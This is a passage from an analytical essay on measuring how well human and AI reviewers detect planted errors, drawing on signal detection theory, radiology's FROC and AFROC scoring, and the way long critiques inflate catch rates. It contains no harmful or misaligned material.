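Ratings also give an AUC. It is 0.80 when straight lines join the three points and the corners, and 0.81 under the smooth curve that fits them. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, warns that straight lines underestimate the area when the scale has few steps, so researchers should compare AUCs only between raters who used the same number of steps. For an AI reviewer, a probability of rejection can replace the rating.

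### Which measures report false differences?

In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein tested the measures on real people whose criterion had changed but whose ability, as far as possible, had not. Participants studied 63 words and then tried to pick them out from 63 new ones, rating their confidence in each answer. They did this twice, with different words. Before one test, the researchers told them that fewer than half the words were old and asked them to aim for 30% "old" responses. Before the other, they said that more than half were old and asked for 70%. In fact, half were old each time. The instructions partly worked, as participants called 41% of the words old when asked for 30%, and 60% when asked for 70%.

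The researchers then randomly divided the 960 participants they had kept into mock experiments of various sizes, repeating this 5,000 times for each size. In each mock experiment, they ran a standard significance test for a difference in sensitivity between the two conditions. With a sound measure, about 5% of these tests should find a difference.

| People per experiment | dₐ | d′ | A′ | H − F |
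|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 23.7% | 21.9% | 27.0% |
| 96 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| 192 | 14.6% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 85.5% |

Balanced accuracy is H − F on a different scale, so the last column applies to it too. The hit rate alone produced a false difference every time. More participants made all the measures worse, because a larger experiment is more likely to detect the small distortion that a change of criterion causes. Replicating the result wouldn't help either, since the distortion would recur.

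The average z-ROC slope was 0.80, which explains why d′ failed. In earlier simulations by the same team, d′ produced false differences at the correct 5% rate when the two distributions were equally wide. Rhodes and colleagues describe similar simulations, published by Rotello and colleagues in 2008, in which measures that didn't match the model behind the data typically produced false differences more than 20% of the time. A′ did badly whichever model was true.

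Levi and colleagues recommend dₐ as the standard measure, and it was clearly the best of the four. But its error rate of 14.6% in the largest experiments is nearly three times what it should be. They attribute this to imperfect estimates of each person's slope, and suggest a stricter significance threshold or more items per person. The instructions may also have slightly changed how well people did, since the evidence for equal sensitivity was that two average ROC curves overlapped. To use dₐ, the researchers also had to drop 269 people who used fewer than three of the ratings, which is too few to estimate a slope.

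Kornbrot reached a different conclusion from an experiment in which four people judged the lengths of lines with confidence ratings from 1 to 100. A′ changed less across criteria than d′ did, which Kornbrot called a surprise. This may be partly because Kornbrot measured changes as percentages, and A′ is 0.5 for a rater who is guessing, while d′ is 0. For a rater with a neutral criterion, a 20% fall in d′, from 1.53 to 1.23, corresponds to a fall of only 5% in A′, from 0.86 to 0.82. With only four participants, the line experiment is much weaker evidence than the memory experiment.

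Nobody in these experiments was looking for planted errors, so the slope could be closer to 1 or further from it when people review papers or code. But the general problem should apply there too, because it arises whenever the formula's curve differs from the data's.

The wrong measure can mislead even if everyone's criterion stays the same. Rhodes and colleagues showed this for interactions, where the question is whether something helps one group more than another. Suppose an AI assistant raises novices' d′ from 0.5 to 1.5 and experts' from 1.5 to 2.5, with everyone's criterion neutral. Both groups gain equally in d′, but balanced accuracy rises from 60% to 77% for novices and from 77% to 89% for experts, so the assistant seems to help novices more.

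### Unequal variance in language models

Language models can depart from equal variance even further than people do. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three small open models (two versions of Llama 3 8B and one of Mistral 7B) on 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The measure of evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer. Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise.

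The z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The two models trained to follow instructions had the lowest, at 0.52 to 0.65. The ranking of A and B reverses at a slope of about 0.57, so slopes in this lower range would leave it unclear which ranks higher.

Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also steadily raised the AUC, by between 0.07 and 0.15 from the lowest setting to the highest. Cacioli had predicted that only the criterion would change. At a higher temperature a model gives different answers, so the items being judged change along with the criterion. The new wrong answers were easier to tell from the right ones by their probabilities, so the AUC rose even though the models hadn't become more knowledgeable. One model's share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

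An AI reviewer judging a fixed set of papers avoids part of this problem, but if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, changing the temperature will change the reasoning. A safer way to trace its ROC curve is to record one suspicion score per item and move the cutoff afterwards. Telling the reviewer to be cautious or liberal may not work well. When Cacioli gave models these instructions, the criterion barely moved, and the cautious prompt lowered dₐ by 0.11 to 0.25.

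The comparison between models is less convincing. At a temperature of 1, Mistral had the highest dₐ of the three (1.97) but the lowest AUC (0.71). If the evidence followed bell curves, an AUC of 0.71 would correspond to a dₐ of about 0.8. Cacioli warns that Mistral's dₐ depends on how one groups the probabilities and prefers estimates of 1.45 to 1.59, but these are also far too high for that AUC. The paper treats Mistral as better than the instruction-trained Llama at telling right answers from wrong ones, although Mistral's AUC is lower. In a hand check, the automatic marking also missed about 30% of correct answers, which could have distorted the slopes.

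This paper's formula for dₐ doesn't match its definition of s. The formula multiplies z(H), rather than z(F), by s, which is right only if s is the signal width divided by the noise width. The paper defines s as the noise width divided by the signal width.

### A rule for choosing

The kind of data should decide the measure.

| Data | What to report |
|---|---|
| Confidence ratings on flawed and clean items | AUC, plus dₐ and the slope if the z-ROC is roughly straight |
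| One accept-or-reject verdict per item | H, F, d′ and c, with a check on the slope |
| Choices between a flawed and a clean item | Percentage correct |
| Verdicts at a known share of flawed items, with known costs | Expected cost of the misses and false alarms |
| Verdicts on flawed items only | Hit rate, with no claim about sensitivity |

Researchers can check whether a ranking depends on the slope by dividing the difference in z(H) between two raters, or between one rater's two conditions, by the difference in z(F). For A and B, this ratio is (0.84 − 0.25) / (−0.25 + 1.28), or 0.57. If the true slope is higher than the ratio, the rater with fewer false alarms is more sensitive, and if it is lower, the other rater is. If the ratio is near or below zero, the ranking holds under any plausible slope. If it is between about 0.5 and 1, researchers can't rank the two from verdicts alone and need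 to collect confidence ratings.

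## Free-response scoring: methods from radiology for open-ended critiques

Measures such as d′ need one judgement per item, but an open-ended critique is a list. Researchers who score how well radiologists read scans have the same problem. A patient may have no tumours, one or several, and the radiologist may mark any number of suspicious places. If researchers scored only whether the radiologist thought the patient was ill, a radiologist who overlooked a tumour in the left lung and marked a healthy spot in the right one would score a hit. Chakraborty, in *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, adds that such scoring wastes information. Experts are more likely than beginners to mark the right place, so researchers who ignore location need more radiologists and more scans to tell the two groups apart.

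In a free-response study, raters mark as many places as they like and give a confidence rating for each mark. The idea comes from hearing research. Egan, Greenberg and Schulman (1961) played brief tones against background noise, and listeners pressed a button whenever they thought they heard one, without knowing how many to expect. Miller introduced a plot for such data in 1969, and Bunch and colleagues applied the approach to X-ray images in 1977. In 1986, Chakraborty and colleagues ran what was in effect a planted-error study, adding simulated lesions (patches of diseased tissue, such as tumours) to images of a model chest. Readers marked suspicious places in grease pencil on a transparent overlay.

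### Hits and wrong marks

Free-response scoring starts from two quantities, each counting only the marks at or above some level of confidence.

- The **lesion localization fraction** (LLF) is the number of lesions correctly marked, divided by the number of lesions.
- The **non-lesion localization fraction** (NLF) is the number of wrong marks, divided by the number of cases.

For critiques, the LLF is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. The NLF is the average number of spurious complaints per text, so it can exceed 1 even though it's called a fraction.

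Free-response scoring divides hits by the number of lesions but wrong marks by the number of cases, because researchers can't count the opportunities for a wrong mark. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty explains that researchers can observe a missed lesion because they know where the lesions are, but they can't observe a healthy spot that the reader considered and decided not to mark. Dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion wouldn't give a sensible number of opportunities either, because readers don't pay equal attention to every part of the image.

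Suppose an AI reviewer reads six texts and gives each complaint a confidence from 0 to 100.

| Text | Planted errors | Confidence in the errors it found | Confidence in its spurious complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed 1 | 3 | 90, 70, 40 | None |
| Flawed 2 | 1 | Not found | 80 |
| Clean 1 | 0 | – | 60, 50 |
| Clean 2 | 0 | – | 30 |
| Clean 3 | 0 | – | None |
| Clean 4 | 0 | – | None |

Lowering the confidence a complaint needs in order to count gives a series of operating points.

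| Lowest confidence counted | LLF | NLF | Share of clean texts with a spurious complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0/6 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 |
| 70 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0/4 = 0 |
| 60 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 40 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 30 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

### The FROC curve

Plotting the LLF against the NLF gives the free-response ROC curve, or **FROC**. The curve shows what share of the errors the reviewer will find at a given rate of spurious complaints that its users will tolerate. Here, the reviewer finds 75% of the errors while making one spurious complaint for every two texts. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, recommend this kind of figure for judging a test for a particular use.

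Two reviewers' curves can be compared only over the range where both have data. If one reviewer's curve stops at 0.2 spurious complaints per text and another's runs to 3, nobody knows what the first would have found with a lower threshold. Chakraborty once assumed, in a model published in 1989, that readers would keep adding wrong marks almost without end as their threshold fell. Real data didn't fit the model, because readers eventually run out of places that look at all suspicious. Extending the shorter curve by guesswork is therefore a bad idea.

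The area under the FROC curve is a poor summary because it can increase when a reviewer makes more mistakes. In the example, the area is 0.33. If the reviewer made six more spurious complaints with a confidence of 10, the curve would extend one unit further to the right at a height of 0.75, and the area would rise to 1.08. A perfect reviewer, who finds every error and makes no spurious complaints, has a curve that is a vertical line, with an area of 0.

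This happens with real readers too. Chakraborty calculated the area for 20 combinations of reader and imaging method and compared it with the ordinary ROC area for the same data. The two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.03), and the slight trend was negative. Some developers of detection software count only the area up to a chosen NLF, but the choice is arbitrary and every reader's curve has to extend that far.

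### The AFROC curve

The alternative FROC, or **AFROC**, keeps the LLF on the vertical axis but replaces the NLF with the share of clean cases that have at least one wrong mark. For critiques, this is a false-alarm rate: the share of clean texts that get any spurious complaint at or above the chosen confidence. Both axes now run from 0 to 1. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* says the change was made because the FROC's horizontal axis has no upper limit.

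The area under the AFROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a higher confidence rating than any spurious complaint about a randomly chosen clean text. It is the average score across all pairs of a planted error and a clean text. A pair scores 1 if the error's rating is higher than the highest rating of any spurious complaint about the text, ½ if they tie, and 0 if it is lower. Missed errors and clean texts with no spurious complaints get the lowest possible rating.

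| Planted error | Clean 1 (60) | Clean 2 (30) | Clean 3 (none) | Clean 4 (none) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Not found | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The total is 12 out of 16 pairs, for an area of 0.75. Measuring the area under the plotted curve gives the same result. The curve rises to 0.50 before any clean text has a spurious complaint, then passes through (0.25, 0.50), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.50, 0.75), and a straight line joins the last point to the top-right corner.

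An area of 0.5 means guessing on an ROC curve, but not on an AFROC curve. A reviewer who makes only spurious complaints, including at least one about every clean text, scores 0. A reviewer who says nothing scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Chakraborty defends giving silence this score by pointing out that staying silent about healthy patients takes skill. The defence is weaker for AI reviewers, because a program that always prints "no problems found" would also score 0.5.

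A reviewer that complains about everything with equal confidence has an AFROC area of 0.5, the same as a silent reviewer, even though it catches 100% of the flaws. The area therefore removes the advantage that such a reviewer gets from its catch rate (LLF). Researchers should still publish the LLF next to the area, since the area alone can't distinguish these two reviewers.

Only the highest-rated spurious complaint about each clean text affects the area under the AFROC curve, so an adjudicator can go down each list in descending order of confidence and stop at the first spurious complaint. But ten spurious complaints about a paper waste more of the author's time than one, and the AFROC treats them alike if the highest confidence is the same. The NLF counts every spurious complaint, so it is also worth reporting if someone has adjudicated every complaint.

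Researchers can also restrict the AFROC area to the false-alarm rates they care about. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on a method for analysing brain scans, uses only the part of the area where fewer than 5% of images contain any false positive, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

The standard AFROC leaves out spurious complaints about flawed texts, such as the one with a confidence of 80 in the example. A variant called AFROC1 includes them by comparing each planted error with the highest-confidence spurious complaint about each text, flawed or clean. In the example, this gives a score of 16.5 out of 24 pairs, or 0.69. Chakraborty recommends the weighted form of AFROC1 when there are far fewer clean cases than flawed ones.

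### Weighted AFROC and LROC

In the ordinary AFROC, a text with three planted errors counts three times as much as a text with one. Chakraborty realised how serious this could be when a researcher asked about bone scans, where a patient may have from a few lesions to a hundred. The **weighted AFROC** gives each lesion a weight, and each patient's weights add up to 1.

In the example, each error in the first flawed text would get a weight of 1/3, and the single error in the second a weight of 1. The reviewer's average score is 11/12 on the first text's errors and 1/4 on the second's, so the weighted area is (11/12 + 1/4)/2, or 0.58. This is lower than 0.75 because the reviewer did well on only one of the two flawed texts. Researchers can also weight errors in the same paper unequally, for example so that an invalid proof counts for more than a wrong page number.

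In the localization ROC, or **LROC**, the reader gives each case only one overall rating and one mark, at the most suspicious place, even if nothing looks wrong. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (Lin and Gifford, 2026) explains that a hit also requires the mark to be within an acceptable distance of the lesion. The curve plots these hits against the false-alarm rate on clean cases. LROC suits texts with one planted error each, like those in FLAWS, provided the study also includes clean texts. It gives no credit for finding a second or third error.

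The same six critiques get very different scores from these methods.

| Method | What counts as a hit | Area |
|---|---|---|
| ROC, using the highest-rated complaint | Any complaint about a flawed text | 1.00 |
| LROC | The highest-rated complaint names a planted error | 0.50 |
| AFROC | Each planted error found | 0.75 |
| Weighted AFROC | Each planted error found, with equal weight for each flawed text | 0.58 |

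The LROC analysis assumes that the complaints the reviewer would have to make about the last two clean texts have a confidence below 90. The ROC area is perfect because the highest-rated complaint about each flawed text is rated above every complaint about a clean one. But the highest-rated complaint about the second flawed text is spurious, and the reviewer missed the real error.

Studies of AI in radiology sometimes score only the AI's overall verdict on each case. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, used a free-response measure for 35 human readers, but compared them with an AI model on case-level sensitivity and specificity. The AI did better on both. It gave one cancer case a probability of cancer of only 0.087, which case-level scoring counts as a miss,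 even though the AI's map of suspicious areas overlapped the lesion in one view.

### The JAFROC figure of merit

**JAFROC** (jackknife alternative free-response ROC) compares readers or conditions by its figure of merit, the area under an AFROC curve. The jackknife estimates the uncertainty in this area by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating. If the area changes a lot, the study is too small to support firm conclusions.

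The six texts in the example are clearly too few. The AFROC area is 0.75 with all six, but 0.83 without the first clean text, 0.92 without the second flawed text, and 0.25 without the first flawed text.

A full analysis also accounts for differences between readers, since a result from five radiologists may not hold for others. The software package RJafroc, which *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Observer Performance* documents, performs these tests and draws the curves. Papers use the name JAFROC for several versions of the figure, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. For example, *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection* uses the weighted area, in which each case counts equally however many nodules it contains.

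### When radiologists had to recall fewer patients

A useful measure of detection should change little when readers only become more reluctant to object. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) had five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. The radiologists could recall as many patients as they liked for further tests in the first session, at most 30 (15%) in the second and at most 20 (10%) in the third. They marked suspicious places on the mammograms of the patients they recalled and rated each mark from 1 to 5. A mark counted as a hit if it was within 60 pixels of the cancer's centre and rated at least 3.

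| Median of five readers | Free recall | 15% | 10% | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancer cases recalled) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Specificity (share of normal cases not recalled) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| ROC area | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| JAFROC figure | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

With free recall, the median reader recalled 16 of the 20 patients with cancer and about 34 of the 180 without it. With recall limited to 10%, these figures fell to 11 and 9. All the case-level measures changed significantly, but the JAFROC figure did not.

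The recall limits made the radiologists miss more cancers, and Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues say the limits reduced their performance. Most of the change looks like a stricter criterion rather than a loss of ability. The median rates give a criterion (c) of about 0.02 with free recall and 0.76 with the 10% limit. The five readers' average d′ fell only from 1.83 to 1.67, and one reader accounts for nearly all of that drop.

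A simpler explanation for part of the fall in the ROC area is that the 10% limit removed ratings that the calculation needs. The readers rated only the patients they recalled, so everyone else was tied at the bottom of the scale. With the limit, this left most of each curve without data, and a straight line presumably filled the gap. If a curve has only one operating point, the area under it equals the balanced accuracy, and each reader's ROC area in that session is within about 0.01 of their balanced accuracy.

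The JAFROC figure is more encouraging, but this study can't show that it is unaffected by changes of criterion. It is calculated from the same incomplete ratings, although readers also get credit for marking nothing on healthy patients, which can offset the cancers they miss. The figure didn't change significantly, but that isn't evidence that nothing changed. From free recall to the 10% limit, it fell by 0.01 to 0.05 for four of the five readers. For the fifth, it rose from 0.59 to 0.73, which almost exactly cancelled out the other four readers' losses.

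The fifth reader was unusual in tending to mark a cancer in only one of the two X-ray views of each breast, which counted as a miss in the other view. Between the first session and the last, this reader's share of correctly marked lesions rose from 36% to 50%, even though the share of patients with at least one correct mark fell from 65% to 55%. So the rise in the JAFROC figure may reflect a change in marking habits more than better detection. Without this reader, the average falls from 0.79 to 0.75.

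Five readers and 20 cancers are too few to settle whether that fall is real. The researchers also used tests meant for separate groups, though the same five readers took part in all three sessions. Every reader started with free recall and finished with the 10% limit, so practice or boredom could have affected the results. A better experiment would vary the order and ask for ratings on every case, including those the reader would not recall.

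### What counts as near enough in a text

Radiologists decide whether a mark is close enough to a lesion by measuring distance. For a round lesion 10 mm across, Chakraborty suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of its centre, but warns against applying such a rule rigidly and recommends asking an independent radiologist about unclear cases. Distance means much less in a text, but the AFROC calculation needs only a decision about whether each complaint is a hit, so a matching rule based on the complaint's meaning can replace the radius. If several complaints describe the same planted error, the scorer should keep the one with the highest confidence and drop the others without counting them as spurious, as radiologists do with repeated marks near one lesion.

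Omissions are harder to score this way. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* lists them among the common errors in radiologists' own written reports. An omission has no location, but scorers can match it by its description instead. The greater difficulty is that the number of things a text leaves out is unlimited. A scan of a healthy chest has a finite number of shadows that could look like tumours, but a reviewer can always ask for one more experiment. Whether such a complaint is spurious depends on what the text was supposed to contain, so researchers need to specify this beforehand.

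Another option, which radiologists call the region-of-interest method, is to divide the text into parts and ask reviewers how confident they are that each part contains a flaw. A reviewer might rate the abstract, methods, results and discussion of every paper, so correct rejections could be counted again. This works for errors within one section, but an inconsistency between the methods and the results doesn't belong to either section alone.

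Whether a text is free of flaws is also less certain than whether a scan is normal. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues treated a mammogram as normal only if the patient's screening was still normal two years later, and a biopsy confirmed every cancer. Few papers have been checked this thoroughly, so someone has to judge whether complaints about clean texts are valid before calculating the AFROC area.

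### Nitpicks

Researchers who use free-response scoring must also decide how to treat trivial complaints. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* shows how much this can matter. Five radiologists looked for abnormalities outside the colon on scans of 49 patients, once at the standard radiation dose and once at about a quarter of it. The researchers first counted a correct mark on any recorded abnormality, clinically important or not, as a hit. The area was 0.67 at the standard dose and 0.62 at the low dose, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

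They then rescored the readings, counting an abnormality as a hit only if it might need follow-up and the radiologist had recognised that it might. Reporting an unimportant abnormality as important counted as a wrong mark. The areas fell to 0.50 and 0.48, about what a reader who marked nothing would get under the usual scoring, and the difference between them was no longer significant (p = 0.72). The radiologists had overrated the importance of more than half of the unimportant abnormalities they found.

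The equivalent for critiques would be to accept a nitpick the reviewer labels as minor, but count it as a wrong complaint if the reviewer presents it as serious. That seems fair, because a correctly labelled nitpick is easy to skip. The second analysis doesn't show that the low dose was just as good for important abnormalities, because it had only 48 targets instead of 143 and could easily have missed a real difference.

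### Complaints without confidence ratings

Most critiques don't include confidence ratings. Without them, the AFROC has only one operating point, and its area is

(1 + LLF − F) / 2

where F is the share of clean texts with at least one spurious complaint. This has the same form as balanced accuracy, so it has the same problem: it can change when only the reviewer's criterion changes. For the reviewer in the example, it would be (1 + 0.75 − 0.50)/2 = 0.63, instead of 0.75 with ratings.

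Asking an AI reviewer for confidence ratings may not help much. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), general-purpose language models checked reports for errors and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. More than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none was below 3. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but the ratings were too bunched to trace more than a small part of a curve. A scale from 0 to 100 might spread them out, or the models might still cluster near the top, using values such as 90 and 95.

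The order of the complaints is a poor substitute for confidence ratings. Every non-empty list has a first complaint, so the top complaint about a clean text would tie with the top complaint about a flawed one, however sure the reviewer was of each. Severity ratings don't work either, because a reviewer can be certain of a typo and unsure about a fatal flaw. A better substitute might be to run the reviewer ten times on each text and count the runs in which a complaint appears. That count would measure how consistently the reviewer makes a complaint, which may differ from how likely the complaint is to be right.

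### Complaints that depend on each other

A reviewer who misunderstands a definition may make five spurious complaints from that one mistake, but some statistical models of free-response data assume that wrong marks are independent. Sun and colleagues fit a smooth curve by assuming that the number of wrong marks per case follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) and that the confidence ratings are independent of each other. They note that Bandos and colleagues (2009) criticised such assumptions as hard to justify. In response, they argue that detection software judges each place on an image separately, and they report that the method still worked well in simulations with mild dependence.

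That defence doesn't apply to language models, which write each complaint with the earlier ones in context. The pairwise AFROC area is safer because each clean text contributes only its highest-rated spurious complaint. The jackknife also leaves out one whole text at a time, so it doesn't count five related complaints as five independent pieces of evidence.

But the texts may also be related. Zubeldia and colleagues made three flawed copies and one clean copy of each paper, and a reviewer who misreads an equation in one copy will probably misread it in the others, so researchers using this design should leave out all the copies of a paper together. Ignoring such relationships can produce false results. Kwon found that a result about planted defects in code disappeared after correcting for clustering. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test with 145 errors planted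 in manuscripts, accounted for clustering by grouping its data by error when comparing reviews with and without the papers' figures.

### Has anyone used it for AI critiques?

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no study that scores AI critiques with FROC, AFROC or JAFROC, though they could have missed one. In radiology, *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* uses the weighted AFROC to compare an AI system with radiologists, and *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* uses it to compare readers with and without AI assistance.

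Studies of critiques mostly report a hit rate, sometimes with a separate figure for false complaints. In the test with 145 planted errors, telling Pixtral-Large to verify the manuscripts raised its detection rate to 0.25 in both conditions, from 0.14 in one and 0.18 in the other. With confidence ratings and clean copies of the same manuscripts, an AFROC comparison could have tested whether the model got better at detecting errors or only complained more.

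Zubeldia and colleagues already have planted errors, clean copies and adjudicated complaints, which are most of what the method needs. For GPT-5.5 on the machine learning papers, an estimated 55% of clean papers got a false complaint with the one-sentence prompt and roughly 45% with the detailed one. Combined with the hit rates, these estimates give AFROC areas without ratings of 0.54 and 0.68. On this measure, the one-sentence prompt would be barely better than reporting nothing, and the detailed prompt would be clearly better.

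These areas are based on the assumption that the false complaints fell on the clean papers at random. Depending on how the complaints were spread, the area could be from 0.42 to 0.79 for the short prompt and from 0.61 to 0.87 for the detailed one.

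## How the length of a critique inflates the catch rate

A reviewer who makes more complaints has more chances to hit a planted error. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims about a program were more likely to catch its bug. Some of the extra hits are accidents, where a complaint happens to be close enough to the error for the matching rule to accept it. Others are real finds that a more reserved reviewer would also have suspected but left out.

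A critique can score high mainly because it is long. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared the error labels that AI judges assigned with those of human experts. One judge setup gave the highest recall for most types of error, mainly because it led the judges to assign more labels.

### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose each complaint has a chance q of hitting a given planted error, independently of the others. All n complaints miss with probability (1 − q)^n, so

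chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.05, the chance grows as follows.

| Complaints | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

A reviewer who makes 20 complaints has nearly three times the catch rate of one who makes five, even though each complaint is equally likely to identify a planted flaw.

Usability researchers have long used this formula. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to data from 11 studies, with n as the number of test users or evaluators, and found a good fit with an average q of 0.31. They had to assume that one person's finds don't depend on another's. That is reasonable for people who work separately, but much less so for the complaints in one critique, which all come from the same reviewer.

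The formula also gives every error the same q, so it usually overestimates how many errors a reviewer will find with a long list. Suppose half the errors have a q of 0.10 and the reviewer has no chance of finding the other half. The average is still 0.05, but the reviewer now finds 20% of the errors with five complaints and 44% with 20, and can never find more than 50%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states the general result that replacing uneven difficulty with its average overstates what repeated attempts will find, even if the attempts are independent.

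*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies language models that attempt the same problem many times. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all problems falls much more slowly if enough of them are very hard. Under the simple formula with q = 0.05, about 14 more complaints always halve the share of errors missed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that if difficulty varies widely enough, each halving instead requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor.

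Complaints in one list also tend to resemble each other. A reviewer preoccupied with sample sizes may make six complaints about them and never check the equations. If the reviewer puts the best complaints first, the later ones have a lower q.

The formula can also underestimate how often complaints hit the error by chance, because reviewers try not to repeat themselves. If a text has 20 passages and one contains the error, 20 complaints, each about a different passage, are certain to include it, but the formula gives 64%.

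The FLAWS results suggest that the formula overestimates the catch rate more often than it underestimates it. GPT 5's first excerpt contained the planted error 9.0% of the time. The formula assumes the same chance for every excerpt, so it predicts that six excerpts would find 43% of the errors, but GPT 5's first six found 30.0%. For DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, the formula predicts 31%, and the first six excerpts found 28.3%. The closer fit could mean that DeepSeek was worse than GPT 5 at putting its best complaints first.

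### Litvak's 100 errors

Litvak drew the 100 planted errors from 62 categories, ranging from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims, and put ten in each psychology paper. The first set was far too easy for current models, so Litvak made later versions harder, partly by deleting text. The deletions included a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed and the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

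Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked a few of its decisions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Litvak's counts. The final column gives the value of q found by solving the chance-hit formula with each system's average number of comments per paper.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Catches per 100 comments | Implied q |
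|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 13.9 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9.4 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 14.3 | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 16.9 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 19.0 | 2.8% |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 18.7 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 20.1 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 22.9 | 3.2% |
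| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 20.7 | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 18.0 | 2.2% |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24.0 | 2.8% |

The ranking by errors caught is almost the same as the ranking by number of comments. If every comment from every system had a 2.5% chance of hitting a given error, the formula would predict ten of the eleven scores to within about eight points. The exception is GPT-5.5 without reasoning, which caught 66 errors when the formula would predict 83. Differences in length could therefore account for most of the spread in the scores, but they may not be the cause, since a better reviewer also has more to say.

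Ranking the systems by catches per comment nearly reverses the order. Reviewer3 moves from last to first, Claude Opus 4.8 from eighth to second, and the two versions of GPT-5.5 from the top two places to the bottom two. This ratio isn't precision, because nobody judged the unmatched comments.

The ratio also favours short lists when reviewers are equally good. Each paper had only ten planted errors, so as a list gets longer, a larger share of its comments point to errors the reviewer has already caught. With q fixed at 2.5%, a reviewer who made 12.5 comments per paper, as Reviewer3 did, would average 22 catches per 100 comments, while one who made 70 per paper would average 12.

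The implied q allows for this and gives a third ranking, with Claude Opus 4.8 first. But it relies on the simple formula, which probably overestimates how many errors long lists should catch, so the models that write them score too low. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on this adjustment, because the version with high reasoning caught more errors with fewer comments. Even so, the difference is only five errors, and Litvak warns against reading much into such small gaps.

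Together, the AI companies' models caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. The systems in the table made 3,641 comments between them, or 364 per paper, so the 93 isn't comparable with the 71 errors that one system caught with 512 comments. Still, the gain from pooling doesn't seem to come from volume alone. Litvak also ran the AI companies' models three times on each paper, and the reruns caught nothing new. If runs were independent, two runs of the best system would have caught about 92 errors. Refine.ink added the most to the best single model's catches, but it cost about $50 per paper, or $8.77 for each error caught, compared with four cents per error for GPT-5.5.

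The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. With 364 comments per paper and a q of 2.5%, the formula predicts that essentially every error would be found, so q was evidently close to zero for these seven.

### When length reflects ability

Suppose a paper has ten planted errors and no other flaws. One reviewer makes eight complaints and another makes three, and each complaint correctly identifies a different planted error. The first reviewer is better, but both average one catch per complaint, and both score three if only the first three complaints count. The first reviewer's list is longer because that reviewer found more errors, so adjusting for length removes the difference the study was meant to measure.

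There is good evidence that the number of complaints can reflect a paper's quality. Nguyen and colleagues gave review systems conference papers that had done well or badly by measures such as citations, awards and reviewers' scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 22.2 comments on the weaker papers and 15.8 on the stronger ones. In a random pair of one weak and one strong paper, the weak one got more comments 83% of the time (counting ties as half). With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the averages were 14.1 and 13.1, and the figure was 61%. GPT-5.5's comment count therefore depended partly on the quality of the paper, while Gemini's barely did.

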